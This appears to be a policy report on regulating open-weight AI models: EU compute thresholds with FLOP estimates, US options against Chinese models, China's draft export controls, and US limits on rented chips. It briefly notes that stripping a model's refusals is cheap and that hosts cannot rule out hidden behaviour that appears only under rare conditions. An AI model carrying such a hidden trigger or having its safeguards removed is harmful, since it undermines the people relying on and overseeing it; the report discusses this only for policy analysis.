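Training compute = number of training passes × operations per pass

For a language model, the second method reduces to the usual six operations per active parameter per token. Using V3's total parameters by mistake would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and put the model far above the threshold. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the number format, so training in 8-bit arithmetic does not lower the count.

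The hardware method helps when a developer has not published its token count. OpenAI reports 2.1 million H100-hours for gpt-oss-120b. Even if every chip had run at full 16-bit speed throughout, those hours would produce only 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At a normal 40 percent utilisation, the total is about 3 × 10²⁴.

The design method gives these estimates for the pre-training of other models:

| Model | Training compute | Share of the 10²⁵ line |
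|---|---|---|
| Puro-2B | 1.7 × 10²² FLOP | 0.2% |
| Trinity Large | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 13% |
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 33% |
| Kimi K3, if trained on 15.5 trillion tokens | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 97% |
| Inkling | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 111% |
| Kimi K3, if trained on 45 trillion tokens | 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 281% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 379% |

With 104.2 billion active parameters, K3 reaches the threshold at 16 trillion training tokens. If Moonshot used only the 15.5 trillion tokens it used for K2, pre-training alone would fall 3 percent short, but the Commission also counts compute used for fine-tuning and for generating private training data. Moonshot could leave out the training of K3's nine teacher models, because the rules exempt compute used to train a model that another model learns from. Even so, K3 very probably crosses the threshold.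 ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI estimates of roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest Chinese training runs. K3 would reach that figure with 32 trillion tokens.

Inkling is closer to the threshold for systemic risk than it looks, because the Commission allows estimates of training compute to be off by 30 percent. If it counts as a model with systemic risk, Thinking Machines gets no exemption for releasing it under an Apache licence.

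### Capable models below the line

The EU AI Act uses a training-compute threshold to identify the most capable models, but efficient training weakens the link between compute and capability. By compute alone, the EU would regulate Llama 3.1 405B more strictly than DeepSeek-V3, even though V3 beat it on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. Training Llama took almost four times the threshold, while training V3 took a third of it.

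The gap should widen with time. Suppose a level of performance required 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023. If better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.68 a year, as Amodei's team estimated in 2020, a developer could reach the same level with 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2026. If the factor were 4, the developer would need only 1.6 × 10²³.

Post-training is even harder to detect this way. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning added about 4 percent to V3's GPU-hours and raised the score on AIME 2024 from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. It added an even smaller percentage to the FLOP count, because the chips ran much more slowly than in pre-training. Distillation can take even less compute.

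The rules for people who modify someone else's model have the same weakness. Under the Commission's rough guide, they become providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For V3, that would be about 890,000 GPU-hours, worth $1.8 million at $2 an hour. Removing a model's refusals costs far less. The underlying test, though, is whether the modification significantly changes the model's abilities or risks, and the Commission could argue that an "uncensored" version of a dangerous model meets it.

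Defenders of thresholds reply that compute is only a first filter. The European Commission itself calls it an "imperfect proxy" for capability. Its advantage is that developers can estimate it before training, when nobody can yet run a benchmark. That matters most for open weights, because regulators cannot undo a release. The Act also gives the Commission several ways to correct the filter:

- It can designate a model below the line as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.
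- A developer above the line can try to show that its model is not among the most advanced. It carries the burden of proof, and it cannot rely on safeguards it has added.
- The Commission must change the threshold or add benchmarks when needed to keep up with better algorithms and hardware, under the text of Article 51 on ai-act-law.eu.

This answers the objection in theory, but the correction could come too late. If the Commission designates a model after its release, the developer takes on new duties, while people who have already downloaded the weights keep their copies.

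The Act's definition of the most capable models creates another difficulty, because they must match or exceed "the most advanced" ones of the day. Moonshot could argue that K3 doesn't qualify, since it trailed the leading US models at hacking in British and American tests. A developer whose open models stay six months behind the frontier could make this argument every year, although each version would be more dangerous than the last. To guard against this, the Commission also considers how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold.

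Governments disagree about which way to move the threshold. France and Germany wanted to raise it to spare local companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the regulatory news service MLex in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to revising it, although tens of models were likely to cross it within months, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. A higher threshold would reduce paperwork but exclude more efficient models. It would make sense only if the Commission were ready to quickly designate models below it.

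Counting total parameters instead of compute would catch large mixture-of-experts models that need little compute. China's government proposed this in October 2026, with a threshold of 2 trillion parameters. But developers choose the number of parameters and can stay just under any limit. In November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model, and claimed that a new design made it as good as models three or four times larger.

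### Washington's options for Chinese models

While the EU sorts models by size and licence, the US debate of 2026 was about where they came from. Days after Moonshot launched K3 in July, Axios reported that the Commerce Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House had been considering measures against Chinese models since 2025. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* and Hindustan Times summarise the report. The New York Times later published its own account, summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Almost everything known about the options comes from people whom neither paper named:

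| Option | Likely effect | Who described it |
|---|---|---|
| Trade blacklist (the Entity List) | US companies would probably need a government licence to use the developers' technology | Unnamed sources in both papers |
| Financial sanctions | US companies could not do business with the developers | Unnamed sources in both papers; Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also raised sanctions publicly |
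| Liability for hosts | US companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted responsibility for failures | Unnamed sources in Axios |
| Supply-chain rules | The Commerce Department could restrict Chinese open models as a security risk | Unnamed sources in Axios |
| Ban on cloud partnerships | US cloud companies could not deal with the Chinese developers | Unnamed officials in the New York Times |
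| Procurement rules | Federal agencies could not use certain models | Unnamed sources in both papers |
| Official security warning | Cautious companies would avoid the models voluntarily | Unnamed sources in Axios |

The two accounts overlap, so officials probably did discuss blacklisting and sanctions. The accounts may not be fully independent, since both papers could have spoken to some of the same people.

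According to Axios, the Commerce Department had circulated draft supply-chain rules in summer 2025, but advisers who favoured light regulation blocked them. Some of those advisers, including Sriram Krishnan, had since left. One source expected a "slower and more durable" approach based on procurement rules, threats of blacklisting and public pressure, rather than an outright ban.

OpenAI's strategist Dean Ball had predicted much the same. He described a strategy of creating just enough legal uncertainty to make banks, hospitals and other regulated companies avoid Chinese models. He thought too much would also scare off the large cloud companies and drive start-ups to less reputable hosts.

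Liability would probably work similarly. A host can test a model, but it has the weights without the training data and cannot easily rule out a hidden behaviour that appears only under rare conditions. If the host had to guarantee the model's security, its safest choice would be not to offer the model.

### The campaign for open weights and the retreat

The pressure increased on 22 July, when Bessent floated sanctions on the same day that Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable.

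Two days later, Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to defend open models. Nvidia also signed an open letter urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions", Mint reports, and its alliance for open security tools grew from a handful of members to more than 230. The New York Times reported that executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta privately developed a shared argument that open models speed up innovation and cyber defence. They feared that OpenAI and Anthropic would persuade the White House to protect their market position. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote publicly that the biggest closed companies wanted the government to remove their open competition.

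OpenAI's position was less clear. It signed the letter after it was first published and told the New York Times that open and closed models both have a role, but that Chinese progress called for a national framework. Yet the same newspaper reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Anthropic declined to comment for the later article. Amodei had written a blog post that broadly supported open models but warned of their misuse in cyber and biological attacks.

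All these companies had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, Meta publishes weights, and Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their clouds. Cheap Chinese competitors put pressure on OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money. Still, K3's successful run through a simulated corporate network was a reason to take the security argument seriously.

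The White House reportedly first preferred bans on particular models to a blanket ban. After weeks of debate among Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, it backed away from those bans too and turned to making US models more competitive. This account of the retreat also relies on unnamed officials. The White House may have only postponed the bans, since industry officials expected no hard measures before Chinese President Xi Jinping's visit in September.

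In November, an unnamed source at a leading Chinese laboratory told Nikkei Asia that developers still worried about a ban, as Singh reported in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The source suggested that US lawmakers could make it illegal to download and run Chinese models.

### How K3's licence helps regulators

It is uncertain whether the US government could ban downloads. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that courts might treat a downloaded open model as "information", which the relevant laws exempt from control. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* uses this argument to show what Moonshot risked with K3's licence.

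A US host could run Kimi K2 without any contact with Moonshot, but most hosts need a contract with the company to sell access to K3. The US government has clear powers over such contracts. The Commerce Department can block technology transactions with companies from countries it classes as foreign adversaries, and the Treasury can forbid dealings with a sanctioned company. The contract requirement therefore makes K3 easier to regulate, while giving Moonshot a possible source of revenue.

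K3's size also makes its use easier to regulate. Analysts cited in Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue sharing deals with US tech giants* expected few users to run a model of 2.8 trillion parameters themselves, which leaves the large cloud companies as the main route to business customers. Rules for a few cloud companies could therefore stop much of K3's commercial use in the United States, but they would not stop people from using gpt-oss-20b, which runs on a personal computer.

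Governments can switch off a closed model much more easily than an open-weight one, because a letter to the developer can't remove copies that people have already downloaded. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter requiring an export licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that access stopped for most of the world within days of the models' release. Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved US institutions.

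That episode gave foreign customers a reason to choose Chinese open weights. French President Emmanuel Macron warned at the G7 summit that sudden shutdowns would hurt both US companies and the economies that build on American AI.

### China's own controls on weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration imposed export controls on the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but it exempted published weights. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) explains that it also exempted closed models less powerful than the best published one. So each stronger open model would have freed more closed models from control. The Trump administration never enforced these rules and formally rescinded them in November 2026.

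China proposed something stricter on 16 October 2026. Under the draft, developers would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, if it meets any of three conditions:

- training compute of at least 10²⁶ FLOP
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place among the world's top ten on a recognised ranking

According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model had reached the compute limit by 20 October, but K3 and three others exceeded the parameter limit. The ranking condition could cover many more, because it includes narrow measures such as training efficiency or the number of requests a model receives. The controls would not cover access through websites and programming interfaces, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026).

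The public consultation ran until 15 November. The draft exempts technology that is already public, which gives developers a reason to publish before the rules are final. Chinese authorities also began requiring companies to register such exports in advance. The registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases.

If China adopts the draft and refuses licences, it could slow the supply of new open models more than any measure Washington discussed in July. But the draft does not require China to refuse them, and ChinaTalk describes openness as one of the Chinese industry's main strengths.

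### The new US rule on rented chips

The Trump administration restricted access to chips instead of models. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced licence requirements for data centres anywhere in the world that provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance, about the power of 750 H100 chips, at one data centre or several linked ones. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts US companies that meet reporting requirements.

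The rule came days after Huang resigned from Nvidia. He had faced scrutiny over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (Associated Press, 2026). Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, and the department will decide case by case.

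Published training figures show roughly what the limit allows. At the speed DeepSeek's chips reached, 750 H100s could finish V3's pre-training in 148 days. Pre-training K3 on 15.5 trillion tokens would take 436 days, too slow for a company that releases a major model every six months. The reinforcement learning runs for R1 and MiniMax-M1 each used 512 chips, fewer than the limit. The rule therefore mainly restricts the pre-training of very large models.

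### Low training costs in the argument over chip exports

Both sides of the dispute over chip exports use the low-cost claims. Opponents of the controls argue as follows:

1. DeepSeek and Moonshot built strong models cheaply, with fewer or weaker chips than their US rivals.
2. Denying China chips has therefore not stopped it from competing, and scarcity may have made its engineers more inventive.
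3. Meanwhile, US companies lose sales and China builds its own chip industry.

DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, which fits the third step. Huang long argued that selling more chips to China would benefit the United States.

Supporters of the controls draw the opposite conclusion from the same low prices. Amodei argued in January 2025 that V3 made export controls more important, because a company that gets more out of every chip gains more from each additional one, and the company with the most chips still gains the most. Supporters can also argue that good engineering accounts for only part of the savings, and that some came from rented or smuggled chips and from American models' outputs, both of which the US can restrict.

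The published costs do not establish whether export controls work. V3's $5.6 million run shows that the controls did not prevent training on that scale, but a company also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers. A control can therefore slow a company considerably without changing the published cost of its final run.

Evidence from late 2026 gives some support to the controls. Singh cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that remote access could account for a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of the year. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company prefers to rent computing capacity overseas. If it lost that access entirely, the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more, because the capacity available in China could not replace what it lost. The Reuters report, carried by The Business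 Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, also estimates that Kimi K4 could slip to about the middle of 2027.

Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was already behind schedule in November. One of Reuters' sources attributed this partly to better defences against distillation at US companies. The rule on rented chips took effect only on 19 November, so it cannot explain the delay up to then, although the source said it could push the release into 2027. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says the two measures differ in timing because blocking distillation affects post-training, and so the next update to an existing model, while limits on computing affect the large pre-training runs behind new flagships.

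These forecasts come from unnamed people and assume that access ends completely, but the US government may still grant licences. Moonshot has also looked for computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Chinese chipmakers still struggle to supply enough training capacity and that it would become clear in 2027 whether their systems can sustain long runs.

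Nobody has established which chips trained the recent models. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US companies may not export to China. If he is right, the export controls failed to keep the chips from these developers, and their models are little evidence of how a company would fare without such chips. The low-cost claims would be much better evidence for either side if the developers disclosed their hardware and let someone check it.

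### What each measure can reach

An irrevocable licence limits the developer, but a government can still forbid a company to host Inkling or punish someone who uses it for fraud. In practice, officials have to be able to find the person running a copy. Measures aimed at chips and new releases can slow the arrival of the next model, but only those aimed at hosts and users affect models already in circulation.

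| Stage | Measures | What they can still reach | What they miss once copies circulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Export licences, limits on overseas rental | Future pre-training runs and the supply of chips for large hosts | Released models, post-training on a few hundred chips, hardware already in use and Chinese-made chips |
| Training | Compute thresholds, notification before a run | Developers of large new models that do business in the regulator's territory | Efficient models below the line and cheap modifications by others |
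| Release | Testing before publication, recall orders, China's proposed export licences | Unpublished weights, later versions and official download pages | Mirrors and private copies |
| Hosting | Sanctions, blacklisting, liability, bans on cloud partnerships | Companies with known customers, especially hosts of models as large as K3 | Hosts in other countries, private clusters and small models on personal computers |
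| Use | Procurement rules, security warnings, laws against specific harms | Public agencies, regulated companies and offenders whom investigators can identify | Private use that leaves no record |
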